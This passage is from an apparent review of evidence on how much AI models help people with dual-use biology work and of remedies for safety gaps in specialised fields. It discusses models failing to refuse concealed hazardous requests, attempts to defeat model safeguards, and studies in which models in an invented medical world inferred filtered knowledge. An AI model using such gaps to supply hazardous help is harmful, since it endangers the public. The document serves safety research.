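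Partial progress gives a clearer sign that models helped. The largest difference was on one of the core tasks, which 68.8% of people with models completed, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), but the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones. In a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

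Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main result proved uninformative, so it is only suggestive. But it makes a very large effect on such tasks unlikely, at least for novices using models from mid-2025.

The participants' behaviour may explain why the effect was small. On one of the harder tasks, people with models requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave wrong technical details. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. On the task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more did no better. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question.

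The models ran without safety classifiers, so filters can't explain the weak result. The trial therefore comes close to testing what happens when a filter fails. However, the models could still have withheld some help because they were trained to refuse.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work that requires only a computer. The researchers gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets, including SecureBio's virology test. Ten novices with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, usually completed one long task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

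Novices with models answered just over 17% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the control group. They were right about three and a half times as often, but still wrong on most of the questions. The headline result, that they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is higher because it is an odds ratio.

People with models did better than the control group on seven of the eight task sets. The exception was a long virology exercise, where they scored 53.4% and the control group scored 58.2%. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues think this meant participants had to read the right literature but didn't have to find it. If so, much of the help a model gives a novice may be in finding the right source. That help could be especially valuable in a small field, where an outsider may not know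 what to search for, but the study didn't test this. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the virology exercise, and some models refused parts of it.

The study also compared the novices with experts who had no AI. Novices with models did better on three of the four task sets for which expert scores were available. They scored 27.7% on the virology test, compared with 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on a test about human pathogens, compared with 31.0%. Experts scored higher on molecular biology, with 32.5% compared with 25.3% for the novices.

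This doesn't mean that a novice with a chatbot is as good as a virologist. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the researchers set out to give the novices ample time. The novices' scores on these question sets also come from the group of ten, a small sample.

Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as novices with models. But on a set of very hard exam questions, novices with models scored 27.8%, higher than the best model alone at 21.1%. The researchers stopped collecting data on that set early because a few participants had found some of the questions online.

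The novices may have lagged behind the models partly because they couldn't tell which answers to trust. When people using models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. These results suggest that, in the earlier example of two fields, a novice would struggle to tell the model's 18 correct answers in the less familiar field from its 42 wrong ones.

### Did safeguards get in the novices' way?

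Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. The figure is the share of cases in which AI annotators, reading what participants had written about their work, found no sign of difficulty with safeguards. Anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty. The percentages in this part of the study are consistent with a total of 77 cases, which is more than the number of participants, so some people may have been counted more than once.

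The tasks also limit what the result can show. Participants answered questions from tests of biological skill, and a model that helps with such questions may be doing what its developer intended. The figure suggests that safeguards in mid-2025 rarely obstructed dual-use work that looked legitimate. It can't show how the same models would have treated openly harmful requests, or whether a provider would have noticed a suspicious pattern over a whole project. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations goes further than this evidence allows.

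The result is still relevant to specialised fields, where a dangerous request can look much like an ordinary technical question. In BioSecBench-Refusal, most systems also carried out most of the tasks whose hazards the experts had concealed. But the safeguards the novices met are now out of date, because Anthropic has put much stricter biology filters on its most capable models.

### Why did the two studies get such different results?

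| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Hands-on laboratory tasks | Questions, analysis and programming |
| Main outcome | Completing three tasks | Accuracy of answers |
| Success without models | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Success with models | 5.2% | Just over 17% |

The choice of models explains little of the difference. Both studies took place in 2025 and gave participants access to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Chance probably isn't the whole explanation either, because a risk ratio of about 3.4 lies outside the laboratory trial's range of plausible values for a typical task.

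The difference is most likely due to the kind of work. On a computer task, a participant can succeed by submitting what the model wrote. Participants with models gave longer answers, more often in numbered steps, and Zhang and colleagues infer that many contained the model's own text. In a laboratory, correct advice is not enough, because a person also has to handle equipment, judge by eye whether something has gone wrong, and repeat the work until it succeeds.

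The two studies also measured success differently. As an invented example, suppose a novice has a 40% chance of completing each of three independent tasks, and so a 6.4% chance (0.4³) of completing all three. If a model raises the chance for each task to 50%, the chance of completing all three rises to 12.5%. A test that scored each task separately would show only a modest gain, even though the chance of completing the whole sequence had nearly doubled. The laboratory trial was too small to detect a change of that size reliably, so it does not show whether small gains at each stage add up to a serious one.

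Together, the results suggest that a gap in refusals gives people more help with knowledge and analysis than with manual skill. That makes it less useful to a complete beginner, who lacks both, than to someone who already knows how to work in a laboratory. The two sets of results could diverge further as models improve, because better answers don't improve a reader's manual skill. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 61% on the virology test, more than twice what novices using models scored in 2025.

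Nobody seems to have repeated the laboratory trial with models from 2026. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that the trial is a poor guide to the worst case. A real attempt would be harder in some ways, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. But a determined person could spend longer than eight weeks, learn to use the models better and combine them with other tools.

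### Developers' thresholds and their tests with experts

Developers rely partly on their own tests, which are less public. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, describes CB-2 as the point at which a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need. Tests for CB-2, unlike the two academic studies, have to involve experts.

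In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place. In September, Anthropic reached the same decision about Claude Opus 5.5 because the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses limited the model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts. In November, it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed CB-2 either.

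*Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, says that in February 2026 Anthropic began to base decisions like these less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a change to the threshold for novel weapons, so the June and November decisions may not use quite the same standard.

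Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and another on a catastrophic scenario. Biologists with PhD-level training who used AI averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. None of their plans was judged fully workable. Like the study by Zhang and colleagues, these trials assessed written work, so they don't show whether the biologists could have carried out the plans.

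The results for Mythos 5.2 are harder to interpret. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, quotes the card's account of an exercise in which expert teams used the model to write research reports. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said that they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. In the other scenario, about rare-earth elements, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports that teams had written with Opus 5.5.

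However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. The model may therefore save experts a lot of time without producing a workable plan.

Participants and graders estimated the time saved by imagining what would have happened without the model, not by comparison with a control group, and people can be poor judges of what would have happened. In the laboratory trial, people with models came to think the models helped them less as the weeks passed, while people without models came to think they were missing out on more. At least one group must have started with a mistaken view.

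Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't crossed the higher threshold, but criticises Anthropic for not explaining what result would have shown that it had. The results improve modestly with each model, and he doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The criticism seems fair, because the estimated time to reproduce the reports rose by almost 80% from one model to the next, and without a limit set in advance, readers can't tell whether that should have worried the company.

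Tests with experts are also slow. MCNAIR reports that Anthropic depends on tests that need many people, and that the newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May 2026. Anthropic has released several major models since then, and recruiting dozens of specialists for each one is hard, especially in small fields. Automated tests are quicker, but they measure only what the model can do, not how much it helps a person.

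### Five cases involving working scientists

Trials show what people can do with a model when researchers ask them to, but not who tries to use one for dangerous work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) offers rare evidence on this. It describes the five possible attempts at misuse mentioned in the previous section. Two involved research that could make viruses more dangerous, one concerned how viruses evade the immune system, and two concerned toxins.

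The people in these cases were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries, partly to protect them. Some of the work had clear medical uses. Anthropic became suspicious because of the combination of subject, institution and concealment, and banned the accounts.

Some news coverage went further. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* presents the scientists' purpose as fact in its headline, although the article also quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced".

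Even the scientists might not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A model that reads only a scientist's questions has even less information about the purpose of the work.

How much Claude helped varied widely. In one of the virus cases, filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mainly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and the experimental design. The work on toxins went ahead largely unhindered. The filter was working as designed, because Anthropic had built it to stop novices from making known weapons, and these were trained researchers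 working on new compounds.

The toxin cases show that a safeguard can work as its makers intended and still leave a specialised field largely unprotected. The developer had considered toxins, but had mainly planned for a different kind of user. The gap came from this decision about whom the filter should stop, though testers who saw only the model's answers might have blamed a shortage of safety examples.

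None of the five cases measures uplift, because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without Claude. A virologist can write a grant application unaided, but it would take more than an hour. Anthropic also chose the cases as notable examples, could include only activity it had detected, and left out details that outsiders would need to check its account. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are good evidence that scientists doing sensitive work want to use leading models, but weak evidence about how much danger their use of the models adds.

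### Are novices the right people to test?

Researchers have good reasons to study novices. Novices far outnumber experts, and a world in which any novice could make a weapon would be much more dangerous than the present one. Bettelheim and Owens describe a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought the main threat from AI was that it lowers the barrier for less skilled people and states. About 70% of them thought that AI already made developing a biological weapon meaningfully more likely, or would within two to three years. Novices are also easier to recruit than experts, which makes a randomised trial possible.

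But the group with the largest uplift isn't necessarily the one that adds most to the risk. Suppose that N people attempt something harmful, each with a chance p₀ of succeeding without AI, and that a model multiplies this chance by u. Then

extra successes = N × p₀ × (u − 1)

In an invented example, if 1,000 novices each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and a model tripled it, the model would add 0.2 expected successes. If 20 experts each had a 5% chance and the model multiplied it by only 1.5, it would add 0.5. The real increase depends on how many novices and experts would try, which no uplift study can measure. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, experts' estimates and base rates to connect test results with overall risk, and notes that experts disagree about how seriously to take threats from lone attackers.

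The case for testing experts is stronger in specialised fields. A complete novice is unlikely to know that an obscure hazard exists or how to ask about it, and would probably fail in the lab whatever help the model gave. A trial with novices could therefore show no uplift even if the model answered every hazardous question in the field correctly, which would make a serious gap in refusals look harmless.

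An expert in the field isn't the ideal participant either, because they may already know what the model would say. A trained scientist from a neighbouring speciality may get the most uplift, since they have the practical skills and can spot many errors but lack the field's specialist knowledge. They could also make the best use of the literature search and analysis that current models excel at.

No one appears to have published a randomised trial of how much AI models help experienced biologists in a physical laboratory. Such a trial would be expensive, and realistic tasks might teach participants something dangerous. Researchers could reduce that risk by choosing a harmless procedure from a small field and recruiting scientists who have never worked in it. They could also compare a model with and without safeguards to measure directly how much its refusals reduce the help participants get.

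## What makes safeguards hold better in specialised fields?

Developers can add safety examples, have models reason before they answer, remove hazardous knowledge, or restrict some answers to vetted people. Some evidence supports each remedy, but little of it concerns obscure topics, where few people know the hazards.

### Safety examples from specialists

The simplest remedy is to ask specialists to write safety examples for the fields that safety training has missed. Jiang and colleagues recommend this because they found high violation rates in pharmacology, but they didn't test it. The best evidence for this remedy is indirect. The small models that Zhu and colleagues trained learned to refuse far more hazardous questions in sciences with over 12,000 hazardous examples, and OpenAI restored GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals on one task within weeks of hearing that they had failed. Neither case shows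 whether specialists write better examples than other people.

Specialists should have an advantage where a hazard is hard to recognise, because they can explain why a particular request is dangerous. In Kim and Kim's experiment, a model trained on such explanations answered about twice as many harmless requests as one trained on stock refusals followed by explanations. Specialists also know which harmless questions come closest to the hazard, and a model needs training examples of these to avoid refusing the whole topic.

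The greatest demand is on specialists' time. BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts took 15 specialists and three rounds of review, and Zhu and colleagues' training set has about 30 times that many hazardous examples in chemistry alone. WMDP, a dataset of test questions and documents on hazardous subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure to show how hard it is to obtain good data on such subjects.

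No developer can pay for that in every small field, so it helps to find the gaps first. Marshall and colleagues suggest that testers write more prompts for any BioTIER theme on which models do badly. The theme that nearly every model answers is an obvious candidate, since it has only about a dozen prompts. Developers could then write training examples for that theme alone, provided they keep those examples separate from the test. Marshall and colleagues have held back some prompts so that they can detect models trained on the published ones.

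### Safety material earlier in training

Safety examples usually come after pretraining, when a model has already been trained on the scientific literature. Three studies from 2026 introduce them earlier. This approach is attractive for rare topics because safety training would cover as many subjects as the pretraining text itself if every hazardous passage in that text came with a warning.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful passages to explain the risk and turned the worst ones into examples of refusals. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on safe text, adding this material from the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or not at all. When the models generated text in the usual way, those that received the material after 20% or 60% were generally the safest. Before any later safety training,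 the models trained only on safe text were the least safe. Average scores on general tests stayed between 35.6% and 37.2%, so adding the material had little effect on ability. Models that started earlier also received more of the material in total, but those that received the most weren't consistently the safest, so timing seems to matter too.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after each passage of the pretraining text. They hoped this would teach the model to check its own output as it writes and stop when the output becomes unsafe. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model became better at classifying text as safe or unsafe, and it resisted attempts to defeat its safeguards better than an ordinary model did. But both models almost never complied with direct harmful requests, so the study doesn't show whether the method improves refusals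 of such requests, which is where the gaps in specialised fields appear.

The largest gains come from *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which added a stage between pretraining and later training. For each of 185,000 harmful and harmless prompts, the model wrote a document setting out the goal, the relevant knowledge and the possible consequences, then wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A second model discarded poor examples, and the first model trained on the rest.

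In a model with 4 billion parameters, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on general safety tests fell from 34.1% to 6.6%. The model's average score on tests of general ability rose from 47.6% to 73.1%, although part of that gain probably came from learning to follow instructions, which the starting model had not yet been trained to do. The stage of training made a large difference. When Zhao and colleagues used the same reasoning examples in mid-training, 7.5% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 22.8% when they used them in ordinary fine-tuning.

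The gains also lasted through further training on general examples with no safety content, after which the 4-billion-parameter model's rate was 7.6%, compared with 13.6% for a model that had skipped mid-training. Jiang and colleagues suspect that further training on scientific text erodes refusals, so this could help the makers of specialised models. However, training only on hazardous prompts eliminated harmful answers but caused many more refusals of harmless requests. The best balance came when a quarter of the prompts were hazardous.

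None of the three studies used a test designed for specialised science, and all three rely on general-purpose models to prepare or check the safety material. Sam and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters to rewrite the harmful passages, and Li and colleagues used a classifier with only 0.6 billion to write the verdicts. If such a model doesn't recognise an obscure hazard, it gives the passage no warning or even labels it safe. Moving safety material into pretraining therefore extends it to more text but doesn't supply the missing expertise.

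### Reasoning before answering

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to recall why a request is dangerous. Jiang and colleagues tested three Claude models on SoSBench with this feature off and on. The table shows the three models' policy violation rates overall and in pharmacology, the field where most models did worst.

| Model | Overall, off | Overall, on | Pharmacology, off | Pharmacology, on |
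|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.427 | 0.141 | 0.784 | 0.374 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.237 | 0.106 | 0.356 | 0.112 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.177 | 0.145 | 0.288 | 0.210 |

The improvement from reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet is among the largest any remedy has achieved on specialised scientific prompts. But reasoning didn't consistently help most in the weakest field. It cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's violations by about half in pharmacology and by 85% in psychology, while Claude 4 Sonnet improved most in pharmacology. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less overall, and its violation rate in chemistry rose from 0.128 to 0.166, which may be chance.

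Reasoning also doesn't make every model safe. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a rate of 0.849, slightly worse than the 0.798 of the company's V3, which answers directly. The benefit may depend on whether the developer trained the model to consider safety while it reasons.

When Jiang and colleagues let four models reason for longer, violations rose in the two that show their reasoning, one of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and fell slightly in the two that hide it. The way the benchmark counts violations explains at least part of this difference. The judge treats visible reasoning as part of the reply, so a model that works through hazardous details and then declines can still violate the policy. Longer reasoning creates more chances for this, while final answers become only slightly safer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better with some reasoning than with none, but adding more didn't help.

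Reasoning makes each answer slower and more expensive. Jiang and colleagues allowed reasoning models up to 5,120 tokens (words or parts of words) and the other models up to 512.

The reasoning models they tested all date from 2025, and the newer evidence is less direct. Zhao and colleagues found that mid-training worked less well when they left out any one of the parts on intent, knowledge and consequences, which suggests that the content of a model's reasoning matters as well as its length. In BioSecBench-Refusal, asking models to assess a task's risk improved their detection of concealed hazards only a little. Reasoning can help a model use information about a danger from its training data, but if a small field's literature never covers misuse, that data may contain nothing relevant.

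### Removing hazardous knowledge from a finished model

Failing to refuse a hazardous question does less harm if the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Jiang and colleagues tested it on Mixtral, an open-weight model, with unlearning data that covered biology and chemistry.

| Field | Violation rate before | After |
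|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.792 | 0.572 |
| Chemistry | 0.670 | 0.658 |
| Medicine | 0.842 | 0.832 |
| Pharmacology | 0.960 | 0.974 |
| Physics | 0.774 | 0.804 |
| Psychology | 0.796 | 0.808 |

Only the biology rate changed much, even though chemistry was also a target. Mixtral's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 68.2% to 67.1%. In a second, smaller model, the biology rate fell only from 0.930 to 0.870, and accuracy again dropped by one point.

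These rates may understate the benefit, because the benchmark also counts a partly wrong answer as a violation. A model that has lost the relevant knowledge but still answers would score almost as badly as before, although its answers would be less useful. The method brought no improvement in neighbouring fields, so a developer would need unlearning data for each rare topic, and somebody would again have to identify the topic first.

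### Filtering the pretraining text

Removing hazardous text before pretraining prevents a model from learning from it. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, did this in two steps. A program first searched each document for terms from a list of hazardous biology terms, and cleared about 92% of documents without further checks. A small classifier could then identify which of the rest to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

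Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. On a version of a hazardous-biology test that made guessing harder, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. This is much stronger evidence than a low score alone, because the researchers controlled each model's training text. But the models were small, and the one trained on unfiltered text answered only about half of the original test's multiple-choice questions correctly. It is uncertain whether filtering works as well in a leading model, which can infer more from the text that remains.

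The filter was also broad. For most of the pretraining text, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged, 8.4% of the total. For a smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end of training, they used the classifier and kept nearly half of the flagged documents. This matters because most text about pathogens is harmless and useful.

Filtering training data may work better for small literatures than for large ones. In the trivia study by Kandpal and colleagues, BLOOM's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold drop in the number of relevant documents. If the same is true of hazardous facts, a filter that catches 90% of the documents on a topic would lower accuracy by only about 10 points, and one that catches 99% would lower it by about 20. The 99% filter would leave 100 documents on a topic that started with 10,000,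 but only one on a topic that started with 100.

Filtering works only if the filter recognises the topic. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of terms from 24,453 documents that other researchers had collected. Such a filter could completely miss a hazard described in terms that are not on the list.

A model may also infer what a filter has removed. Li and colleagues tested this in an invented medical world, where they treated questions about a drug's side effects as legitimate and questions about which drug would cause a particular harm as dangerous. They removed text that answered the dangerous questions, but their small models still learned which drugs caused which harms from the text about side effects. All the models refused direct requests, but attempts to defeat their safeguards succeeded 31–43% of the time. Removing every mention of harmful effects cut that rate to nearly zero,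 but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Inserting verdicts in the text instead gave 75.0% accuracy and a success rate of 2–8% for such attempts. Real medicine is messier, but many scientific facts can also be used both to predict an effect and to find what would cause it.

Filtering seems to have opposite effects in different studies. It protected O'Brien and colleagues' models, but the models that Sam and colleagues trained only on safe text were the least safe. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on what the filter is meant to prevent. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a model that isn't trained on them can't easily reproduce it. A general tendency to comply with harmful requests needs no special knowledge, and a model may have to be trained on text about harm to learn to avoid it. If so, developers should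 remove precise technical details but keep text that explains why a subject is dangerous.

To go further, O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about hazardous biology. This did not clearly help, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous-biology test. They suspect that the text made the models more familiar with the subject and better at exploiting cues in the questions.

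The filtered models could still use hazardous information in text that a user supplied. This is less of a concern because a person who has found the text can already read it, though a model may make it easier to understand. Removed knowledge can sometimes be restored, but O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering made this much harder than safety measures added after pretraining did.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removal in a leading model

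A recent example from cybersecurity applies removal to a much larger model, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks when it trained the model. *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from InternetUA, says Moonshot removed it from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to preserve general programming skill.

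Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, which makes their effect unusually easy to measure. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3%. The cuts therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement between the two generations.

Hacking depends heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep, so it is probably harder to remove than a set of biological facts. Moonshot also had the modest goal of not publishing a model that extended what open-weight models could do in cyberattacks. It reported a score of 85.7% for a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek, and the cuts moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it. The example suggests that in a hazardous scientific field, removing knowledge will achieve least where a capable model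 can rebuild it from general skills.

### Access for verified researchers

Unlike the remedies above, tiered access takes account of who is asking. Marshall and colleagues recommend that developers base access on BioTIER's three tiers. Verified scientists would need institutional oversight to get answers about dual-use research. Only researchers checking that developers had removed the highest-risk material from pretraining data would get answers about that material. Developers could keep tighter limits on officially controlled agents, even for verified scientists.

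Anthropic already does something similar with its most capable model, offering the Fable version to the public and the less restricted Mythos version to vetted organisations. O'Brien and colleagues suggest another design for closed models, in which the developer removes dual-use knowledge from the model and keeps it in a database that the model can consult only for trusted users. If the model failed to refuse a harmful request, it would do less harm because it would not contain that knowledge.

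The case for tiered access is strongest where a request alone doesn't reveal its purpose. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, a simple comparison of harms favours blocking only when answering a malicious request does more than 999 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. If vetting users reduces the malicious share to one in 100,000, the harm must be more than 99,999 times as great, so a block that is justified for the public may not be justified for verified researchers.

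However, verified researchers are better able to use a dangerous answer, so each malicious request could do more harm. All five possible attempts at misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September involved working scientists, some of whom might have passed a check of their identity and employer. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that checking intent is much harder than checking identity. They also warn that people could share accounts or impersonate a qualified user, and that institutions differ in how well they oversee research.

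Small laboratories would probably bear more of the burden. A large university has staff to document its safety procedures, while a start-up with five employees or a laboratory in a country with little formal oversight may struggle to prove that it qualifies. Specialists in small fields could also have difficulty, because a reviewer who doesn't know the field may be unable to tell whether an unusual project is legitimate. Developers could reduce the burden by accepting approval from a scientific society or a partner institution, but each additional route would also need protection against fraud.

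People who are refused access can often go elsewhere. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their tests on four leading closed models in July, at least one of the four answered about 60% of the hazardous prompts. The most permissive model in their full study answered 95%. Restricting a closed model mainly inconveniences honest researchers if an open-weight model is nearly as capable. Restrictions are more valuable for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. Marshall and colleagues cite a May estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones, which suggests this added value may be short-lived.

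### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main cost | Use for rare topics | Does it remain in a downloaded model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from specialists | Refusals rose in sciences with many examples; nobody tested the specialists' contribution | Specialists' time | Good, once someone has identified the hazard | Yes |
| Safety material earlier in training | Success rate of harmful requests fell from 34.1% to 6.6% on general tests | Preparing and checking large amounts of text | Untested; depends on who labels the hazards | Yes |
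| Reasoning | SoSBench violation rate fell from 0.427 to 0.141 in one model | Slower, more expensive answers | Helps if the model knows about the danger | Only if the user leaves it on |
| Unlearning | Biology violation rate fell from 0.792 to 0.572 in one model | About one point of general accuracy | Limited to topics in the unlearning data | Yes |
| Filtering pretraining text | Chance-level scores on a test of hazardous biology | Loss of harmless text | Good for small literatures that the filter recognises | Yes |
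| Tiered access | No measured effect on misuse | Vetting, delays and excluded researchers | Helps when the topic is known but the purpose is unclear | No |

The right safeguard depends on why a model answers dangerous questions. If it can explain a danger but doesn't act on that knowledge, safety examples or reasoning may be enough. If it doesn't recognise the danger, someone has to supply the missing expertise, and removing the hazardous details may be safer in the meantime. If the developer has deliberately allowed the topic because many scientists need it, more safety training would only make the model less useful to them, and tiered access fits better.

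Some remedies also take longer than others. A developer that discovers a gap can retrain refusals or adjust a classifier within weeks, but filtering the pretraining text usually has to wait for the next model. If the model is open-weight, even a quick repair applies only to the new version, because the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.
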